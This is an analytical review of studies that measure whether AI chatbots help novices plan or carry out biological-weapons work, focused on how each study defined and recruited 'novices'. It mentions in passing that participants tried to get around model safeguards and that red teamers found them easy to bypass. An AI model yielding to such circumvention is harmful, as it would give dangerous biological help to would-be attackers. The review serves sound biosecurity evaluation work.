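The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, although one would expect the students to gain more if AI mainly helped novices. But the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get past the safeguards. The gap could come from the models, the participants' training or chance.

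The students were not typical undergraduates either. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. This was possible because the eligibility criteria required at least one biology course but set no clear upper limit. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare them with the experts. About half of the students used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts, but OpenAI found no sign that this experience affected accuracy.

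Everyone in the trial also had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. These precautions are sensible when the subject is biological weapons, but they mean the volunteers differ from would-be attackers in more than their training. The trial was the largest of its kind at the time. Amazon has since recruited 527 participants for its own study.

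### Anthropic's employees and contractors

Anthropic has run several planning trials with people it calls novices, but it gives few details about them. It reported the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came from Sepal AI, an outside contractor. They had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

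The Sepal participants scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it. The employees scored 27% and 57%, and one of them reached 91%. Anthropic put the overall uplift at about 2.1 times. Every plan still contained critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop the plan from working.

The system card and Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) both refer to uplift for "novices", but neither gives the participants' education or laboratory experience. An employee of an AI company could be an accountant or a former biologist, and would probably be better than most people at using the company's chatbot. The two control groups had nearly the same average, which suggests that the employees didn't start with much more relevant knowledge than the contractors. The groups were small, though, and the employees and contractors used different versions of Claude, so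 their gains are hard to compare.

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025, Anthropic used only outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% in the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% in the group with Opus 4. Anthropic's uplift figures, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, are each Claude group's score divided by the control group's score.

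These participants came from Sepal AI and Mercor, and Anthropic discloses nothing else about their backgrounds. It gives no eligibility criteria, degrees, subjects, laboratory experience or previous use of AI, although elsewhere in the system card it calls the people who used the two models "novices". Both firms supply AI developers with contract workers, many of whom have specialist degrees, so the participants could have ranged from laypeople to people with substantial scientific training. In September 2025, Anthropic cited the trial's results as a sign that AI could help a "non-expert malicious actor", again without describing the participants.

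The missing details matter because Anthropic judged the results largely by a ratio, which depends heavily on the control group. Anthropic considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and uplift of five times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just below the lower threshold. Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule out the risk, and other evidence supported the same conclusion, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

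If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have given a ratio of about 2.9, above the lower figure. A slightly less educated control group could easily have averaged 22%, although a less educated group using Claude might have scored lower too. A control average of 25% also makes a ratio of five impossible, because even perfect plans would give a ratio of only four. Anthropic had an alternative criterion based on raw scores, so the results could still have caused concern.

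The ratio also depends on the marking scheme. Anthropic first reported an uplift of 2.1 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then lowered it to 1.53 after Deloitte revised the scheme.

Anthropic did define "novice" for another test in the same system card. In the summer of 2024, it collected answers to 33 questions about biological weapons from novices with STEM degrees, "intermediates" with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planning trials used the same definition of a novice.

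In the question test, Anthropic had Claude answer alone as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice", instead of having the novices work with it, and compared its answers with the experts'. The test was therefore a benchmark of Claude's own performance and didn't measure uplift. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33 questions, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern.

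Anthropic has continued to run trials of this kind. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic scenario.

### The 57 people in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, give the fullest account of who took part. Their project was in effect two studies with different participants and tasks. The ten people they label "non-STEM" answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while the 47 Python programmers with STEM backgrounds did long coding tasks, usually one each.

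An appendix lists the education of each of the ten. Five had degrees in the arts or media: two in English, and one each in communications, film, and creative writing and journalism. One had a master's degree in psychology, and another was studying for one with a concentration in neuroscience and behaviour. One had studied sociology and kinesiology, the science of human movement. Of the two who had studied computing, one had a two-year degree in computer science and was working towards a bachelor's, and the other had taken some college courses in computer networking and anthropology.

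The label "non-STEM" is only roughly right, since computer science is a STEM subject and neuroscience and kinesiology involve some human biology. In its own summary, Scale AI says the group came from "humanities backgrounds", which is true of about half of them. The paper's main text gives philosophy and political science as examples of the group's subjects, but neither is on the list. The five arts and media graduates count as laypersons, since the list shows no scientific or technical training for them. But all ten people had been to college, and at least seven had a bachelor's or master's degree, so the group was not a cross-section of people without science training.

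Zhang and colleagues give much less detail about the 47, whose education ranged from undergraduate to graduate level. At least some had engineering backgrounds, but the paper doesn't list their subjects, so it is unclear how many had taken a biology course at university. Zhang and colleagues classed people in both groups as biology novices based on what the participants reported about themselves.

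The participants with experience of AI included "expert red teamers", people skilled at making AI models misbehave. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many there were or which group they belonged to. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who worked on site, and the acknowledgements thank Scale's red team, so some of the ten may well have been professional red teamers.

This affects the study's finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Getting past safeguards is part of a red teamer's job, and an ordinary novice might find it much harder. The figure is also based on what participants wrote, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it.

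Ten people completed about 390 tasks from the question sets, or nearly 40 each, judging by the study's breakdown of tasks. Each person alternated between working with and without AI and so served as their own control, but we can't tell from this whether ten other people with similar degrees would have gained as much. More people took part in the coding tasks, but only about 15 worked on each task, and each person worked either always with AI or always without it.

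Both groups generally did much better with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical virology problems, the ten scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. An answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Among the programmers, average scores on one coding task rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another, everyone scored zero with or without AI.

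The exception was the longest task, a virology exercise that the STEM group had up to 13 hours to complete. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI added little because they had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, so people with technical training could do much of the work unaided. Novices elsewhere in the study had to find their own sources, so some of their uplift may have come from AI helping them search.

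### What the figure of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so someone who answers 5% of questions correctly has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, or 18% of questions answered correctly.

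This fits the paper's accuracy figures, which rose from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. "About 3.4 times as accurate" would therefore be a better description than "4.16 times". The 95% confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is also for the odds ratio. Novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong on this measure.

The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies are fairly close when success is rare, as it is here, but differ more as success becomes more common. If accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4, although people would be only 1.6 times as accurate. The difference between 4.16 and Anthropic's 2.53 is also not evidence that the Scale AI participants gained more, because Anthropic divided one average score by another, and its participants drafted plans, for which they could earn partial credit.

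### How the novices compared with experts

Expert scores were available for four of the question sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three. The experts could use the internet but not AI or help from colleagues. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the human pathogens test, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

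The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half for the same sets. With more time, the experts might have checked more sources and scored higher. This weakens the claim that AI brought people without biology training above the level of experts. It doesn't explain the difference between novices with AI and novices without it, because both had the same time limit.

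The novices' scores also aren't evidence that they had acquired expert judgement. On the molecular biology questions, a model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices with AI. More than four-fifths of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, but they weren't very good at recognising a correct answer. When they reported being completely confident, their average accuracy was only about 45%, compared with about 35% for people working without AI.

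### Reflection AI's "novice threat actors"

A small trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) comes closest of these studies to testing laypersons. An outside firm recruited people with non-STEM backgrounds and no education above undergraduate level. Reflection AI makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, so it tested whether Beam would help "novice threat actors" more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

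The eligibility criteria set a maximum but no minimum, so people with no education beyond school or with a history degree could take part. Reflection AI does not say how many participants had degrees, what they had studied or how much they had used AI. The analysis covers 20 people, ten with each model, and excludes another who didn't finish. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. A specialist then marked each plan against 14 criteria.

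Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novice threat actors. The trial can't support this directly, because it had no internet-only group and so did not measure uplift. It does show that most of these people could not write a useful plan in five hours with either model. But the one high score deserves more attention than the median of zero. If one person in ten can do that well with a model's help, a developer needs to know whether that person had unusual ability, relevant knowledge or luck, and Reflection AI gives no information about them.

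The models' safeguards may also have affected the scores. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its Claude 4 trial so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Reflection AI doesn't mention removing them from Beam or Kimi K3. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a participant gave up after repeated refusals or followed bad advice, because both result in a zero.

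### Who was eligible

The table shows the least and the most training that the published criteria allowed, leaving out OpenAI's expert group.

| Participants | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MIT students and instructors (Soice and colleagues) | None stated | No graduate-level science training |
| Students in OpenAI's trial | One university biology course | None stated |
| Anthropic's planning groups, 2025 | None stated | None stated |
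| Question group (Zhang and colleagues) | None stated | Non-STEM background; little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Coding group (Zhang and colleagues) | STEM background and Python | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Reflection AI's participants | None stated | Undergraduate education, in a non-STEM subject |

The same person could qualify as a novice for several of these studies. An English graduate who once took a biology elective could have joined OpenAI's student group or Reflection AI's trial. A final-year biology student would have been eligible only for OpenAI's group, and would probably have started with a considerable advantage over the English graduate. Criteria that set only a minimum or only a maximum level of biology background allow wide variation within a group, so readers also need to know the participants' actual backgrounds.

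Two groups labelled "non-STEM" had results that seem to conflict. The question group in the Scale AI study beat experts on most of the tests that allowed a comparison, while nearly everyone in Reflection AI's trial scored zero. But the groups were less alike than their shared label suggests. Only three or four of the ten people in the Scale AI group would have met Reflection AI's criteria, because the others had studied computing or gone beyond a bachelor's degree.

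The tasks also differed. The Scale AI study's participants mostly chose between statements that experts had written, and they could use several models and the internet. Reflection AI's participants had to produce a whole plan with one model and no other source. Either difference could explain the results even if the participants had the same education. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to give the same task and model to groups with different amounts of training. OpenAI came closest in 2024, when its experts and students did the same five tasks, but it gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4.

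## Who took part in laboratory studies

Researchers who test people in a wet lab usually define a novice by hands-on experience and set no limit on education. Both Active Site and the Los Alamos team recruited this way, so their participants could know a good deal of biology and still count as novices.

### Screening by time at the bench

This definition suits what the studies are trying to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether AI could supply practical skill. People who have already practised the techniques would probably succeed with or without a chatbot, so recruiting them would mostly raise the baseline, while people who have only attended lectures on the techniques still have to learn to carry them out. A degree doesn't distinguish these groups very well, because one biology course may involve months of laboratory work and another almost none.

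Recruitment was probably a consideration too. Hong and colleagues needed about 150 people who could come to a laboratory near Boston five days a week for eight weeks of the summer. They advertised at local universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Students are the people most likely to have that much free time, and a rule against university science would have excluded many of them.

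Active Site's two-week limit on earlier practice applied only to growing mammalian cells, assembling DNA, and a standard method of measuring genetic material, so a chemist with ten years of pipetting experience could still have qualified. Applicants also had to be adults with enough English to follow written technical instructions.

If Jia and colleagues are right about how quickly people learn, an applicant close to the limit might already have known some basic techniques, but most of Active Site's recruits seem to have been well below it.

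### The 153 people in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues describe 81% of their participants as undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32% from other STEM fields, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. The average age was 24 in the control group and 23 in the AI group.

Most participants had very little hands-on experience with the trial's five tasks. A survey scored their earlier laboratory experience from 0 to 30, with up to six points for each task. On this scale, 84% of participants scored 10 or less, and the average was between 4 and 5. About half of that average came from pipetting, which the two-week limit did not cover. The averages for growing cells and for assembling DNA were each below one point out of six.

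It is less clear whom the trial counted as "undergraduates". The paper's table of qualifications lists 22 people with only a high-school diploma, 95 with some college education but no degree, and seven with a two-year degree. These 124 people are 81% of the 153 participants, so Active Site may have counted everyone without a bachelor's degree as an undergraduate. Some of those with only a high-school diploma may have been about to start university, but others may never have studied beyond school, and they would be the trial's nearest equivalent to laypersons. Another 22 people had bachelor's or master's degrees, and the rest did not give their education.

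The figures for subject of study don't quite agree either. The same table puts 134 people, or 88%, in STEM and only nine outside it, with the others interdisciplinary or missing. People from outside science and engineering made up between 6% and 18% of the trial, depending on which figure is right. They were too few to support a separate conclusion about them.

Laypeople were a small minority. No participant reported having a doctorate, so the trial included no known scientists from other fields, although its rules would have admitted them.

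They also averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, compared with 100 in the general population. A score of 115 is higher than roughly five people in six would get. Only 127 participants took the test, which was given at the end of the study, and those who had dropped out by then might have scored differently. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

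### Eight weeks without a teacher

Participants worked in four-hour sessions and received safety training but no instruction in biology. For each task, Active Site gave them a goal, and they had to choose a method, learn to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but the organisers did not let them study the tasks outside the laboratory.

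The warm-up task was to pipette accurately. The core sequence was to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within a cell. Together, the tasks represented building a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that could not infect anyone.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Two coordinators collected and shuffled everyone's samples, so the scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

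Hong and colleagues note that the study was easier than a real project in several ways. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they did each task separately, without having to combine the steps into one continuous project. Active Site had also simplified some of the steps, especially the DNA assembly. Someone who succeeded at all three core tasks had learned some useful techniques but had not shown that they could run the whole project alone.

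### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In Active Site's own summary, the group with AI had higher success rates on most of the individual tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
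| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widens to 80% with AI against 63% without, and becomes significant. This is some evidence of a real effect, but it is not conclusive, because Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number, and one of them was fairly likely to look significant by chance.

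The AI group's lead in producing a virus came partly from its lead in growing cells, since only people who had grown cells could attempt the virus task. About 53 people with AI and 42 without it got that far. Of these, 14 people with AI (26%) and nine without it (21%) produced the virus. AI's advantage at the virus task itself was therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and recorded how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, and a few people who started well could put their group ahead at several steps in a row. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people start and make progress, even when they did not finish.

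Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that someone like these participants would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For a task at which 20% of people succeed unaided, this implies that about 28% would succeed with AI, with a range of 15% to 52%. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

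Most of this uncertainty comes from the trial's low statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, because so few people in the control group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on the core sequence. That odds ratio would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12% in the share of people who could do all three tasks. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%.

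The result on the core sequence is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. It doesn't show that AI made people do worse, because the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

Participants' opinions were less favourable to AI than the step-by-step results. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced it would have helped. The researchers suggest that watching someone do a technique may teach it better than reading a description. This fits the decision to screen by hands-on experience, since a biology student who has never seen healthy cells under a microscope needs the demonstration almost as much as an English student does.

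AI users could have asked for visual help too, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. In the METR essay, Righetti gives this as a reason the trial might underestimate what people could achieve with the same models. But neither heavier AI use nor more uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, so encouraging people to use AI more might not have changed much.

### Wrong advice that novices did not catch

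In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's records. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, the only one at which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. They did this part entirely on a computer, so a chatbot should have been particularly useful.

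Rodriguez and colleagues found that people who requested the right materials did not always know which ones to use. Active Site had recorded 60 people in the AI group as requesting materials, and 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct result, which suggested that the other 44 knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four chose the right pieces but a method that could not join them.

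That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the original 56 but 41% of these 29, so the manual work may have been much easier for novices than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate because nobody knows how the others would have done with a correct plan. The 29 may also have been more careful or knowledgeable to begin with, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench too. Still, 17 of the 29 failed, so correct advice alone was not enough for most people.

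The models' frequent wrong advice helps explain the bad plans. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but by Active Site's original count the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

Some of the 31 people with unworkable plans may have misunderstood or ignored good advice, so the models may not have caused every mistake. But people who received bad advice often failed to correct it, even though they had eight weeks, the ordinary internet and unlimited attempts, and Active Site returned test results on submitted samples within a day. A participant who learned that the product was wrong still had to work out whether the problem was the plan or their own lab technique, and a beginner has good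 reason to suspect their technique.

The participants differed much more in knowledge than in practice, which complicates the definition of a novice by bench experience. Checking a plan for assembling DNA requires knowledge more than practice, so a student who had taken a genetics course might have noticed a mistake that an engineering student would have missed. The published results do not show whether this happened, because Active Site ran its subgroup analyses only on the task of growing cells.

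Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that newer models handle badly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices more than experts, who could already recognise a wrong answer and ask a precise question. The trial's estimate of uplift therefore applies to models that are now out of date. A novice whose chatbot is usually right will have fewer errors to catch, but there is no reason to think they will be better at catching those that remain.

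### Ten employees at Los Alamos

When OpenAI (2024) announced its partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, it said their study would test both novices and "existing professionals / PhDs". The pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in 2025 included only novices, ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience.

The researchers describe the employees as coming from a "diverse pool" and do not report their education. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) calls them "nonexperts", which is no more specific. The ten could therefore belong to any of the four groups of novices, though probably not biology undergraduates. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies record participants' demographic details as fully as ethics rules allow.

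The task was a three-day procedure for getting harmless bacteria to make a protein. Five people could use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, and the internet, while five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test did not find the protein in one person's sample from each group, leaving three confirmed successes with ChatGPT and two without.

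With such small groups, a difference of one person is almost no evidence of the size of any uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The task was also too easy to show much, since most of the control group completed it. Because staff helped participants, it is also hard to know how many would have succeeded alone. Still, people with no laboratory experience, whatever their education, could complete a common biological procedure in a few days with the internet and a little help.

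Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in such studies and concentrate on how people use AI and where they go wrong. They add that a representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit, and that the aim should be to learn how uplift works in different kinds of people. This is a reasonable defence of small pilots, which can reveal problems that success rates alone would not show. But it makes the missing information about education more important, because without it readers cannot connect what the researchers observed to any particular kind of person.

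A novice's ability to catch bad advice depends partly on the kind of mistake the model makes. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers were confused, but they could see that the instruction was wrong. In the Active Site trial, novices could not spot a wrong piece of DNA by eye, because one tube of clear liquid looks like another.

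### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic has also run a wet-lab pilot with eight participants. Hong and colleagues mention it among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both. Eight people are too few for a useful estimate of uplift, but the pilot could have helped Anthropic design a larger trial.

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates at working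 out why an experiment had failed.

The figure of almost five times is for writing protocols. The institute did some of this testing in a real laboratory, but writing a feasible protocol is not the same as carrying it out. In the Active Site trial, 17 people with a workable plan for one task still failed at it. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the baseline.

The finding about laboratory tasks is closer to what the Active Site trial measured, but "can succeed" is a weak claim, since more than half of Active Site's control group grew cells without AI. To tell whether AI made the difference in the institute's studies, readers would need to know who the participants were and how often similar people succeed without AI. Transformer refers to a "non-expert" in one finding and "novices" in the other, and either word could describe a school-leaver or a chemist with a doctorate.

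If the institute's novices did gain much more than Active Site's, better models could be the reason, but the institute's novices might also have had a different amount of training, easier tasks or more help. Both organisations' results could be correct for the people they tested.

### Later evidence

Laboratory trials are slow to repeat. According to the METR essay, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In the essay, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on the 2025 trial for its laboratory evidence about novices. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were testing newer models on a problem that participants had faced more than a year earlier. This kind of test can show that the models' advice has improved, but not how much better people would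 do with it.

The review contrasts the trial's results with the much larger gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, and the difficulty of learning a technique from text would help explain it. But the participants also differed. Active Site's science students may have needed less help understanding what they found online than some of the people Zhang and colleagues tested.

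Active Site says that it intends to repeat its trial as models and users change, and that the same method could be used with more experienced people, such as doctoral students. Comparing results over time will be informative only if each new group of novices resembles the last. The two-week limit does not guarantee this, because a group of only biology students and a group of only historians could both meet it.

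## Whether novices are the right people to study

In July 2026, Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights published the most explicit definition of a novice, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets a maximum level of participant training for each of four types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons. It also explains why the study excluded everyone outside those limits.

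### Amazon's floor and ceiling

For biology, participants must have completed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, such as genetics or epidemiology. Anatomy, nutrition and ecology don't count. At most, they can have started but not finished a biology major or minor, or have equivalent experience from a job or hobby. This range is much narrower than Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", who could be almost anyone outside the field.

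The minimum biology requirement is lower than it sounds, because Advanced Placement classes, which American teenagers take at school, meet it. Someone who left school at eighteen with one such class could take part. A biology student a month from graduating could too, but a biology graduate could not. The upper limit applies only to training in biology, so a physicist with a doctorate who once took a genetics course also seems to be eligible.

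Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and answered questions about their degrees, relevant courses, use of language models, age, citizenship and military connections. The organisers checked every registration by hand and matched people to a type of weapon based on their knowledge. This left 527 participants, of whom 139 worked on biology. The paper doesn't break them down by degree or subject.

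Each of the 139 participants spent six hours writing a plan for a fictional lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Forty-nine people had an unreleased AI model from the start, and the other 90 had an ordinary search engine. Half of those 90 came back for a second day and spent four hours revising their plans with the model. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. The second measure is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day might have come from the extra four hours.

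At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorist operations graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a measure of quality rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant and appeared in both comparisons.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four types of weapon. The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans made with its help, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. On average, the technical specialists gave these biology plans a 7% chance of leading to a successful release, while the operational specialists gave them 25%.

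Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of these figures with a database of 89 past biological plots, in which 23 of the plotters (26%) used an agent. This is an odd comparison for a study of novices, since the real plotters could have had any amount of training.

The biology result is fairly good evidence that this model gave people in this range little help with planning, especially as the extra time on the second day should have favoured the model. But the standard was demanding, because a model that greatly helped people write a plan from scratch but not revise one would not have met it. The study also couldn't show what anyone would have managed in a laboratory.

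### The argument for excluding everyone else

An appendix to the paper gives the reasons for the two limits. They amount to three premises:

1. People below the floor can't turn a model's guidance into action, and they face so many other obstacles that the model adds very little risk.
2. People above the ceiling already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without a model, so including them would inflate the measured effect.
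3. Most safety frameworks ask whom a model newly enables, and people above the ceiling are not among them.

If all three are true, the people between the floor and the ceiling are the only ones worth testing.

### Whether laypeople can act on the guidance

The first premise assumes something that an uplift study could test. Gupta and colleagues expect an unskilled person to struggle at every stage, beginning with the names of chemicals. But chatbots are very good at explaining unfamiliar terms, so a model might remove that obstacle. The existing evidence on whether it would remove enough of the others is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten participants in the question group, most of them non-scientists, outscored experts on three of four sets of written questions when they had AI. But almost all of Reflection AI's participants failed to write a useful plan.

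The premise is also hard to reconcile with such a low floor, because if a layperson has no realistic chance of success, one biology class at seventeen is unlikely to change that. To separate people who can act on technical guidance from people who can't, the floor would have to be much higher, perhaps a year of laboratory courses. Gupta and colleagues set no floor for nuclear weapons, the one study of the four open to laypeople, because they thought introductory courses would be of little use and the main danger was smuggling.

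The claim about risk is plausible for an individual layperson but doubtful for laypeople as a group. Righetti also thinks that an individual layperson is very unlikely to succeed, even with a much better model than today's, but there are so many laypeople that they make up nearly half of the people AI adds in his estimate.

A better defence of the floor is that people with a little training can show roughly how well laypeople would do. If participants who have taken a biology course write poor plans even with the model, laypeople using it will probably do no better. This inference is reasonable here because the technical specialists rated most of Amazon's biology plans as poor.

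A study that finds no uplift because both groups did well can miss uplift among people with less training. Suppose that 60% of people with one biology course succeed at a task with or without AI, while 10% of laypeople succeed without AI and 50% with it. A study that used Amazon's minimum level of training would report no uplift and miss the large effect among laypeople.

### Whether trained people are already capable

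The second premise is much harder to defend. Amazon's ceiling is an unfinished degree, so the premise implies that everyone who has completed a biology degree can already plan or carry out a biological attack. Righetti estimates that about 80% of people with doctorates in wet-lab biology could not do the laboratory work in his scenario today. Aum Shinrikyo's specialists tried to carry out a biological attack and failed. If Righetti is even roughly right, most people above Amazon's ceiling lack something they would need, and a model might supply it.

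A weaker version of the premise, that AI helps experts and novices in different ways, may be true. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, experts in the relevant field are more likely to get speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting from AI than wholly new basic skills. But this doesn't mean the help experts get is harmless, since someone whose project has stalled on a single problem may need only troubleshooting.

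In a randomised comparison, trained people would usually reduce the measured effect, contrary to the claim that they would inflate it. People who can already write excellent plans raise the baseline and so leave less room for uplift. Trained people would inflate the effect only if they gained more from the model than novices did, and developers would urgently need to know if that happened.

The claim does hold for two of the study's secondary measures, the share of expert-level instruction and the chance of a successful release. Both cover only plans made with the model, with no control group's results to subtract, so a skilled participant's own knowledge could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

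### Whom the thresholds ask about

The third premise fits the lower tiers of most frameworks fairly well, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also have thresholds for people with more training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, includes a category of "highly skilled individuals", who work alone and have post-doctoral expertise but limited access to facilities.

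Even for the lower tiers, the third premise can't justify the ceiling without the second. A biology graduate who can make a weapon only with a model's help is newly enabled in the ordinary sense of the words. To exclude the graduate, Gupta and colleagues have to assume that the graduate could have made the weapon without the model.

Amazon's ceiling also excludes biology graduates, although they fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, an undergraduate STEM degree. Amazon's floor excludes other STEM graduates, such as a civil engineer who has never taken a college-level biology course. Of the graduates in Anthropic's example, Amazon's biology study would accept only those who specialised in a subject other than biology and took a life science course.

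Amazon can design a study around its own threshold, but Gupta and colleagues present their criteria as covering most of what developers' frameworks mention, and an appendix lists Anthropic's phrase about undergraduate degrees alongside their own definition. The study left out biology graduates, who are probably the STEM graduates most likely to succeed. That omission matters to anyone using the study to judge Anthropic's threshold.

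### The case for studying trained people first

When the Active Site trial found no significant uplift on its core sequence, some people in biosecurity objected that it had tested the wrong group. They worry more about people who have some training but lack a particular skill or piece of knowledge, and expect AI to help these people before it helps beginners.

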